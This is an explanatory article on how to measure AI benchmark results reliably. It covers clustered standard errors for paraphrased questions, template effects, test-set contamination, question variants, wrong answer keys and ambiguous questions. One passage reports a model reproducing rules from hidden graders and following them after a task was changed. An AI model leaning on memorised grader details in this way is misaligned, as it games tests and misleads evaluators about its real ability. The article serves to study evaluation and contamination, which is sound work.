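An evaluator who asks 500 questions in five wordings each gets 2,500 results. Treating those results as independent gives a standard error of 0.92 points, but the true figure is 1.84.

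Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *N* is the total number of results, *s̄* is their average, and the sum covers all pairs of different results *i* and *j* within each group, counted in both orders. When results in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel and the two formulas agree.

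When every question has the same number of wordings, a simpler method gives practically the same result. The evaluator averages the scores across each question's wordings, then calculates the ordinary standard error of those 500 averages from their actual variance.

The size of the correction varies between benchmarks. MGSM, which asks each mathematics problem in several languages, is the closest of Miller's examples to a set of paraphrases. Grouping the versions of each problem nearly doubled its standard error. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Grouping those questions tripled the standard error for DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51 for RACE-H.

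Grouping also matters when planning a test. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Two hundred questions in five wordings each would make 1,000 prompts but would not be enough, because wordings of the same question are not independent. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one makes the comparison more precise. If each score has a standard error of 1.84 points and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.84 points, compared with 2.60 for two separate sets of questions.

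All of this assumes the evaluator wants what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the 500 questions are fixed and only their wordings vary, so the V_question term disappears. The standard error is then √(V_wording/(*nm*)), or 1.00 point with one wording and 0.45 with five. Paraphrases are therefore much more useful to someone who cares about a particular set of questions, such as a company testing a chatbot on its own list of safety rules.

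The figure of 0.92 from pooling all 2,500 results is half the correct error for the target domain and twice the correct error for the fixed questions. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same pattern in real data, using repeated runs rather than rewordings. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each. For the typical model, the pooled margin of error was about half the correct margin for new problems and about twice the correct margin for those 99. With the correct margins for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

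NIST's summary of Keller and colleagues' work recommends a generalized linear mixed model as another way to estimate generalized accuracy. This method treats each question's difficulty as a random draw and estimates the spread of difficulties together with each AI model's ability. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from plain averaging but had narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

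No analysis can make up for having very few questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of them. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot answers those questions consistently. But if questions on public affairs varied as much as those in the example, the standard error for the wider subject would be at least 8.5 points, however often Full Fact repeated or reworded the 22 questions.

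### Separating wording from chance

When a model gets one wording of a question right and another wrong, running each wording several times can show whether the wording or chance is the more likely cause. The wording is more likely if the model gets four out of four right on one wording and none out of four on the other, while chance is more likely if it gets two out of four right on both.

The same comparison works for a whole benchmark. V_wording, as defined above, combines the true effect of wording, V_w, with chance variation between runs, V_run. If the evaluator runs each wording *r* times and averages the results, the variance between wordings of the same question is V_w + V_run/*r*. The evaluator can estimate V_run from the variation between identical runs, then subtract V_run/*r* from the variance between wordings to estimate V_w.

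A small pilot is enough for this. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem. An evaluator who will then mark five answers per question should normally use five wordings rather than repeat one. If the 0.05 in the example consists of 0.03 from wording and 0.02 from chance, five runs of one wording give a standard error of 1.97 points. One run of each of five wordings gives 1.84, because new wordings average out both kinds of variation.

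Repetition alone helps little on many tests. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs, so even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and the benefit would probably be larger at higher temperatures.

Some published margins of error nevertheless include only the variation between runs. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 tasks. Under the published margins, the score ranges of neighbouring models did not overlap in four of 16 pairs. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the ranges overlapped in all 16.

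### When every question shares the wording

The formula for *n* questions and *m* wordings assumes that each question has its own paraphrases, so it leaves out the effect of a shared template. With *t* templates, each used on every question, the variance of the score gains a term:

V_question/*n* + V_wording/(*nm*) + V_template/*t*

Suppose templates typically move the average score by 1 point, so V_template is 0.0001. With five wordings per question, the standard errors are:

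| Questions | 1 template | 5 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.10 points | 1.90 points |
| 50,000 | 1.02 points | 0.48 points |

With a single template, no number of questions can bring the error below 1 point.

Ignoring this term makes large tests look more certain than they are. Messing simulated this effect with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, using LLM judges in place of the human voters. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% margin of error worked reasonably well for 100 matches. For 2,000 matches, it contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the margin had shrunk around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

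Rewordings can behave like templates if a benchmark reuses them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that sharing one person's data can expose other people. It has nine questions about each of 97 short scenarios, and each question has the same five wordings in every scenario. Averaging out the effects of those wordings would therefore require more wordings, not more scenarios.

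Averaging over templates also reduces how much a developer can gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would raise a model's rating by an expected 56 points with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the gain to 32 points.

### Errors that every wording shares

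Averaging over many wordings reduces only the errors that vary from one wording to the next, so it can't correct for topics the benchmark leaves out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech. More prompts and judges would make its score more precise, but the score still wouldn't measure coded hate speech.

The answer key is also the same for every wording, so averaging doesn't correct errors in it. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 96% whether the benchmark uses one wording or fifty. These errors can even make a result look more reliable, because the model loses the same points each time and its score barely changes.

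A paraphrase set can at least help locate such questions. If strong models miss a question in only some wordings, the wording may be at fault. If they miss it in all of them, the question may be very hard or the answer key may be wrong. NIST likewise suggests using difficulty estimates to find questions that may be faulty. An expert then has to work out the right answer, because a hard question and a wrong key can produce the same scores.

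## Can changed questions stop memorised answers from raising scores?

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where many benchmarks and their answer keys are also available. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, a model can answer from memory. This biases the score because the model does better on the benchmark than on other questions of the same topic and difficulty. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of the questions in a subject and has also memorised the answers to half the questions in a benchmark. It scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, a bias of 20 percentage points. Averaging over paraphrases removes this bias only if the memorised answers don't help the model with the new wordings.

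Models may benefit from very little exposure to test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on web text that included the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. With a single copy of the test in the training data, the models predicted its text better than any amount of training without the test should allow. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the result may not apply to bigger ones.

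Some current models have clearly seen benchmark questions, as Qin, Xie and colleagues report in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). They tested four base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next HumanEval problems in their original order, with the official solutions and even a misspelling of "example". The table shows how many questions each model reproduced in full, including the answer. The last column shows how much each model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell when Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question wrong.

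| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 78.0 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 16.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it probably lowers scores too much, because a model may be able to solve a memorised question without relying on memory. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. These figures imply that it answered about 92% of the reproduced questions correctly and 86% of the others. Memory may therefore have added only a few points to its GSM8K score, or much more if ERNIE had also seen the other questions but didn't reproduce them.

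### Why a model may also recognise a paraphrase

Rewording a question works best when a model has memorised only a string of words. But training on "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?" with the answer "Mercury" can also teach the model the fact, so it can answer reworded versions too. The model then knows the answer, but its score is still biased because it had special preparation for the facts in the benchmark and not for the rest of astronomy.

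Yang and colleagues (2023) showed early on that memorising one wording of a question can raise a model's score on another wording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, they trained models on reworded test questions and then tested them on the originals. The models matched GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K.

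The reworded questions also went undetected by the usual contamination checks, which look for long runs of words shared by a training text and a test question. These checks can also detect contamination where there is none, for instance when two unrelated questions have the same answer options. Yang and colleagues used their own detector and found previously unknown contamination in widely used training sets.

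*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models were more sensitive to rewording where contamination was greater. Rewording questions may therefore remove part of the advantage of memorisation. Measuring how much requires a model's results from before and after it saw the test.

### Twenty ways of changing the questions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, made this comparison by contaminating models on purpose. They first ran three tests on 14 models for signs of contamination by five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places. They kept the ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, that passed every test on every benchmark.

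The researchers then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, meant to imitate an accident, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 other examples and trained the model on the mixture for one pass. For intensive contamination, meant to imitate cheating, they trained the model on only the test questions for three passes. Accuracy on the original questions rose in most cases, and the models' general ability to predict text stayed about the same.

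Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of changing the questions. Sixteen kept the meaning, for example by adding typos, substituting synonyms, translating the question or reordering the options. Five of the sixteen combined several changes. In the other four, a language model wrote a new question based on the old one.

They judged each method by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change.
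- Contamination resistance is the share of *changed* questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the *original* questions.

In this example with five questions, the contaminated model got all five of the originals right.

| Question | Clean model, original | Clean model, changed | Contaminated model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
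| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The clean model's result differs between the two versions only on question 3, so fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. On the changed questions, the two models differ on questions 3 and 4, so resistance is 3/5, or 0.6. The contaminated model's score falls from 100% on the original questions to 80% on the changed ones, but without contamination it would have scored 40% on the changed ones. An evaluator who looked only at the contaminated model might wrongly conclude from the fall that the change had worked.

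Comparing total scores can also mislead. On a five-question test, if the clean model got questions 1, 2 and 3 right on the original version and the contaminated model got 3, 4 and 5 right on the changed one, both would score 60%, even though their results would match only on question 3.

The table shows some of the MMLU results, averaged over the ten models. The large combination adds background text, changes the question's vocabulary and sentence structure, and rewrites, reorders and adds answer options.

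| Change | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation to Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Large combination | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question on basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Synonyms made almost no difference to resistance. Under mild contamination, even the large combination kept the results the same on only about two more questions per hundred than the unchanged MMLU did. Some methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on some benchmarks, but none did on all five. Sun and colleagues tried the four methods that produced new questions on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. These methods had higher resistance than the unchanged version on both, but their fidelity was low.

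No method scored well on both fidelity and resistance when Sun and colleagues averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks. Translating RepliQA into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966 under mild contamination, but the fidelity was probably high only because the clean models got nearly all the questions about invented people and places wrong in any language. The high resistance suggests that models have trouble using facts they memorised in English when the question is in Chinese.

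### Why the two measures conflict

Light rewording leaves most of the cues that help a model remember the answer, and heavier rewording, which removes more of them, can easily produce a different question. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a question about the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide became a much harder one about how that reaction compares with other acid-base reactions. In another, adding "In the United States" to the question "At what age can you vote?" made the answer in the key wrong.

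New questions can also seem resistant because they are easy. If a clean model already gets almost all of them right, training on the originals can hardly improve its score. This could explain the last row of the table. If the clean models got about 65% of the original questions right and nearly all of the new ones, fidelity would be about 0.65 and resistance close to 1, even if memorising the originals would have helped on harder questions.

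The conflict is probably hardest to avoid in tests of knowledge. If a question tests whether a model knows that Mercury has the shortest orbit, every faithful version has to ask for the same fact, and a model that learned it from the leaked question will know it. But in a test of arithmetic, the evaluator can change the numbers and still test the same skill, although none of the 20 methods did this.

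### When fidelity is the wrong goal

High fidelity is useful for an evaluator who wants only to remove the effect of memory, but it also preserves any bias in the original benchmark. Suppose a clean model scores 80% on questions in exam-paper style and would score 70% on the same questions as users phrase them. Rewriting the benchmark in users' words would correct the wording bias, but it would change the result on at least 10% of the questions, so fidelity could not exceed 0.90. Paraphrases that kept the exam-paper style might have higher fidelity while still overstating the model's performance by 10 points.

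Sun and colleagues assume that the original benchmark is high quality, and treat low fidelity as a reason to check the new questions by hand rather than proof that they are bad. For a benchmark with doubtful wording, comparing the changed questions with a sample of real ones makes more sense. A good change would bring a clean model's score closer to its score on that sample, regardless of fidelity.

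### Turning one problem into many

A content-changing variant is a new question made from an old one by altering its numbers, objects or conditions, so that the answer may change. Take this school mathematics problem:

> Maya buys 4 boxes with 6 pencils in each and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?

With 4 boxes, 6 pencils in each and 5 given away, the answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. An evaluator can turn the problem into a template by replacing the name with a blank and the three numbers with *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is then *x* × *y* − *z*, and a program can produce as many variants as the evaluator wants, each with its own answer. For example, with 17 boxes, 24 pencils in each and 39 given away, the answer is 369.

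A model that has memorised only the answer "19" will get the variant wrong, but one that has memorised the method, multiplying and then subtracting, may still get it right. Leaked material can include the method. ERNIE, for example, reproduced GSM8K's worked solutions as well as the final answers. Variants from a template therefore can't show whether a model could have found the method by itself.

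*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 variants of each. The 25 models it tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. The paper presents this as evidence that language models have limited ability to reason logically, which is a much broader claim than contamination.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models. The 50 variants of a problem are not independent, for the same reason that paraphrases aren't, so they used a generalised linear mixed model with a separate baseline difficulty for each template. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The others may still have been affected, because a model that gets 80 of the 100 original problems right has a standard error of 4 points, and the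 test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had described the range as not significantly larger. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

For the original pencil problem, γ is log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 6 + log₁₀ 5, or about 2.1. For the variant with 17, 24 and 39, it is 4.2. Długosz and colleagues then estimated the chance *P* of a right answer with the formula

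log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = template baseline + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ

where "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. If variants are harder only because of their larger numbers, β₂ accounts for the drop and β₁ is close to zero. Of the eight models with a significant change, four no longer had one once the formula allowed for number size.

The other explanations varied by model. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed no drop when it could write Python code to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B lost accuracy on the variants only when the prompt used the original wording of the worked examples, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this except patterns learned from training data. All 20 models were open-weight and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

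### Do newer models also do worse on variants?

Kelly and colleagues say that few benchmarks test whether frontier models can answer close variants of a question, and cite *GSM-Symbolic* and a 2026 paper by Luo and others as exceptions. The available results suggest that scores still drop on such variants, though less for stronger models.

*InvariantBench* tested 15 models on 1,200 problems, each in four equivalent forms. Accuracy dropped by 1–5% for the stronger models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues tested variants of GSM8K and MATH problems with the same underlying structure. All the models they tested, including versions of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, lost substantial accuracy.

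Qin and colleagues repeated a test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the solutions and marking programs to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These are big drops for models from late 2026. But without results from people or from a model that wasn't trained on the original tasks, it's hard to say how much of the drop came from familiarity with the originals and how much came from the changes making the tasks harder.

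The evidence about Kimi is more direct. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a program checks an AI agent's work with tests the agent can't see. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When Kimi-K3.1-Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. In the 2026 experiment that Qin and colleagues were repeating, Schaeffer and Räuker had also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi kept following the old rule.

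### Memory, difficulty or a faulty question?

A model can score lower on variants because it had memorised the originals, because the variants are harder, or because some of them are faulty. For example, a program that changes the numbers in the pencil problem might produce 4 boxes of 6 pencils with 30 given away. The formula would then put −6 in the answer key, which no sensible reply will match.

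Researchers have often treated lower scores as a sign of memorisation without ruling out the other causes. *PertEval* (2024) combined several changes to multiple-choice questions that were meant to preserve the knowledge each one tests. The models it tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were noticeably less accurate on the changed questions. Most answered both the original and changed versions correctly for fewer than half the questions, though all did better than the 6.25% expected from guessing twice among four options. *PertEval* concludes that ordinary benchmarks greatly overstate what models know.

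Its results don't show that memorisation caused the drop, because requiring two right answers would lower the figure even if a model had memorised nothing. Sun and colleagues' large combination of changes also altered nearly a third of the MMLU results of uncontaminated models, so heavy rewording can itself affect scores.

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 points lower on science questions when they were paraphrased. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation as one possible reason, but acknowledges that the study included no contamination check and that some paraphrases added or left out information.

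Comparing the tested model with a clean model, one that has not seen the benchmark, helps separate these causes. Suppose both score 78% on the variants, but the tested model scores 90% on the originals and the clean model scores 85%. Harder or faulty variants can explain the clean model's 7-point drop. The tested model drops 12 points, and the extra 5 are evidence of memorisation. The two models should have similar scores on the variants, because harder questions lower the scores of models of different ability by different amounts. A model whose training data ends before the benchmark's publication is a good choice for the clean model, and people can also serve as a comparison by taking both versions.

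Other controls separate the causes further:

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | See whether the model gives the *old* answer to the new question, such as 19 pencils instead of 369 |
| Harder variants | Test people or clean models on both versions, and compare features such as the size of the numbers |
| Faulty variants | Have experts solve the variants without seeing the key, especially those that every strong model misses |

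In a controlled experiment, researchers can also leak only part of a benchmark. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) trains models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and holds back the other 659. Training can change a model's results for reasons other than memory, for example by teaching it the expected answer format, but those changes should affect both halves. An extra gain on the leaked half is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a gain on the whole test. Sun and colleagues leaked every question, so their resistance scores can't separate memorisation from the other effects of training.

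*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) redefines the arithmetic operators in GSM8K problems but leaves the wording and numbers unchanged, to try to keep difficulty constant. In four small models, 21.2% to 78.1% of the original problems showed a statistical sign of memorisation, and none of the altered ones did. The paper argues that only memorised text can explain this. But the altered problems' unfamiliar rules, which ordinary new problems wouldn't have, might also explain it.

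Freshly written questions of matched difficulty provide a cleaner comparison. Writers follow the original benchmark's specification, including its topics, number of steps and size of numbers. People then answer both sets, and the writers adjust the new questions until the success rates match. If a model does much better on the old set, memorisation is a likely reason. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and others tested models on a freshly written set of grade-school arithmetic questions. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were also new, so models' scores on them are unlikely to come from memory of a published original.

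A language model can write new questions more cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models had memorised such questions by asking them to reconstruct parts they could not deduce, such as the exact wording of a wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the new questions, but it doesn't show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones or had correct answer keys.

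Expert questions are expensive. Sun and colleagues put the cost of GPQA's 448 questions at over $120,000, or about $270 each. Developers can also train on new questions as soon as they are public, so benchmark makers have to keep some private or continue writing new ones.

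## When is an ambiguous question a fault, and when is it a useful test?

A new question is useful only if its answer key is right. Sometimes the key is wrong, or lists one answer to a question that reasonably has two. Benchmark makers also write unclear questions on purpose, to test whether a model notices the problem. It helps to separate four cases:

- A clear question can have a wrong answer key. In an MMLU question described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key says that both US net exports and US GDP fall. In fact only net exports fall, because GDP includes the purchase as spending and then subtracts it as an import.
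- An accidentally ambiguous question has a second reading that its writer didn't notice. An example from Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, is the Google search "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and opened in British and American cinemas on November 16. A key with only one of these dates marks the other wrong.
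- A deliberately ambiguous question has two readings because its writer wanted them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, use "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could refer to the river or to a board game.
- An underspecified question lacks information needed to answer it. "Tell me how to reach New York", also from CLAMBER, doesn't say where the journey starts.

The same question can be a fault in one benchmark and a useful test in another, depending on how the evaluator marks it. The film question is fair only if the answer key lists both dates. Some questions are underspecified by accident. One MMLU econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the benchmark leaves out. Requesting the equation is a sensible response, but it earns no point.

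### How common are faulty questions?

According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), Stanford researchers looked for flaws in thousands of benchmarks, and 5% could have serious ones. The most detailed check of a single benchmark is MMLU-Redux, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024). Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the answer key.

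Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. Their sample gave every subject equal weight, and after adjusting for this they estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some subjects were much worse, such as Virology, where 57% of the questions had an error, most often a wrong answer key. In College Chemistry, some long questions had lost their last option because part of the question had taken the place of option A.

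Experts don't always agree about what counts as an error. Their agreement on the type of error, measured by kappa, was 0.96 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 of the 100 questions remained, so the gap between the models tied for first (93%) and those tied for fifth (91%) was about one question. Some other changes can't be due to faulty questions. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, which would require more than 80% of the questions to be faulty. More likely, the evaluators ran or marked the two tests differently.

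Expert checks take a lot of work, so researchers have also used models to find suspicious answer keys. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, EconoTimes reports. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' answer was right on 61. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the second, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

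MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 answer keys among the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only those 34 (40%). Unanimous disagreement was therefore a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the known errors.

If unanimous disagreement catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply a total of roughly 158 (63 / 0.4), or 2.9% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because the 40% comes from errors that experts had found, and errors that are obvious to experts are likely to be obvious to models too.

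### When models agree on a wrong answer

Yue and Vance's method may work less well on harder benchmarks. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) points out that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so agreement among twelve models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance.

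Agreement is also less reliable when questions are difficult. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per medical question. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on the benchmark MedQA and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some answers marked wrong may be right, because the answer key may contain errors, but it seems unlikely that most of them are.

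*From Small to Large* (2026) used a more careful procedure on medical questions. Without seeing other models' answers, Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question and then judged the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, checked every objection. Objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, and for none of 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly. These are still models' judgments, so clinicians need to confirm them.

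### Why faults matter more for strong models

Let *f* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *g* how often its answer matches the key on the faulty ones. Then

score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *g*

As the earlier example of a faulty key showed, a model that is always right scores only 1 − *f*. Faults also make up a growing share of a model's recorded mistakes as it improves. The table assumes that 3% of the keys are wrong, close to the estimate above, and that *g* = 0:

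| Accuracy on sound questions | Recorded mistakes | Share due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.1% | 9% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 76% |

An evaluator who studies the last model's mistakes to learn about its weaknesses will mostly be studying errors in the key.

Faulty questions usually have little effect on the gap between two models. If both models have the same *g*, a 3% fault rate shrinks a 2-point lead to 1.94 points. Similarly, in the medical audit, removing all 125 questions with a confirmed objection raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in the order was that two DeepSeek models, which had tied at 86.83%, ended up 0.31 points apart.

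Rankings can change when *g* differs between models. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong. Model A gets 99% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 94.1%. Model B gets 97% of the sound questions right but matches half the wrong keys, so it scores 94.7%. B could match wrong keys by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, or by memorising the benchmark.

Gema and colleagues found possible signs of memorisation in Professional Law and Formal Logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Another explanation for the law result is that many of those questions are based on US law but don't specify it, so a model that applies US law by default can match the answer key without having seen it.

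### Four ways to mark an ambiguous question

AmbigQA was an early attempt to treat ambiguity as part of the test. Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches that researchers had treated as having one answer each. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and wrote a clearer version of the question for each answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

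Often no one could tell from a question's wording alone whether it is ambiguous. A program that saw only the wording judged this correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) likewise distinguishes ambiguity that takes knowledge to detect from ambiguity that is visible on the surface, as in "Who won?"

The unmarked ambiguity in NQ-Open may have lowered scores considerably. In a sample that Min and colleagues checked by hand, their system correctly answered 13 of 20 single-answer questions (65%), compared with 42% on NQ-Open as a whole. But the sample is very small, with a standard error of about 11 points, and single-answer questions may also be easier in other ways.

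An evaluator can mark an ambiguous question by at least four rules:

- Accept any valid reading. Either release date earns the point.
- Require every reading. AmbigQA uses the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's answers that are valid and *R* is the share of the valid answers that it gave.
- Credit a clarifying question. The model earns the point by asking which event the user means.
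- Compare the model with people. The evaluator asks many people the question and measures how closely the model's answers match the spread of theirs.

Suppose three models get the film question, and 80% of people would answer November 16 while 20% would answer November 4. Model A always replies "November 16, 2001". Model B gives both dates and explains them. Model C asks whether the user means the premiere or the general release. Under the last rule, a model's score is the overlap between its answers and people's answers, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each date. Model B's reply counts as half an answer for each date, so its overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

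| Marking rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid reading | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every reading | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Match with people | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

A and B tie under the first rule, B beats A under the second, and A beats B under the last. C scores zero unless the evaluator rewards clarifying questions, in which case it beats both.

Accepting any valid reading is the simplest way to repair an accidentally ambiguous question, since the evaluator only has to add the missing answers to the key. But it doesn't show whether the model noticed the ambiguity. To test that, the evaluator can require an answer for every reading, though the list of readings can be endless. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", Min and colleagues told annotators to cover at most the three most recent seasons.

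They also preferred complete answers over clarifying questions, which make the user's search longer. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead favors clarifying questions, because the user's reply shows which reading they want. It provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a reference clarifying question. This works best when the possible readings are specific. The natural response to a question like "Who won?" is a general request for more detail, which is weak evidence of the model's ability. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* therefore excludes such questions when scoring response quality.

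Scoring a model by how closely its answers match the spread of human answers makes sense for questions about what people usually mean by a phrase, but on questions of fact it would reward the model for repeating common mistakes.

### Can models tell when a question is unclear?

CLAMBER contains about 12,000 queries and tests both whether a model notices ambiguity and whether it asks a useful question about it. The benchmark's eight categories include words with two meanings, unclear pronouns, instructions with contradictory examples, and requests that lack a time, place or personal detail. Some queries came from AmbigQA. GPT-4 wrote others around ambiguous names and words, and five language experts checked the results.

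In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested five models on a sample in which about half the queries were ambiguous. ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, did best, but its average accuracy in telling ambiguous queries from clear ones was only 54.25%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The smaller models, from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, tended to call most queries ambiguous. People judged about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful.

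Some of CLAMBER's labels are debatable. It counts "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" as ambiguous because the user hasn't described their mother's tastes. A model that called this request clear would be marked wrong, though many users would be happy if it listed ten varied gifts.

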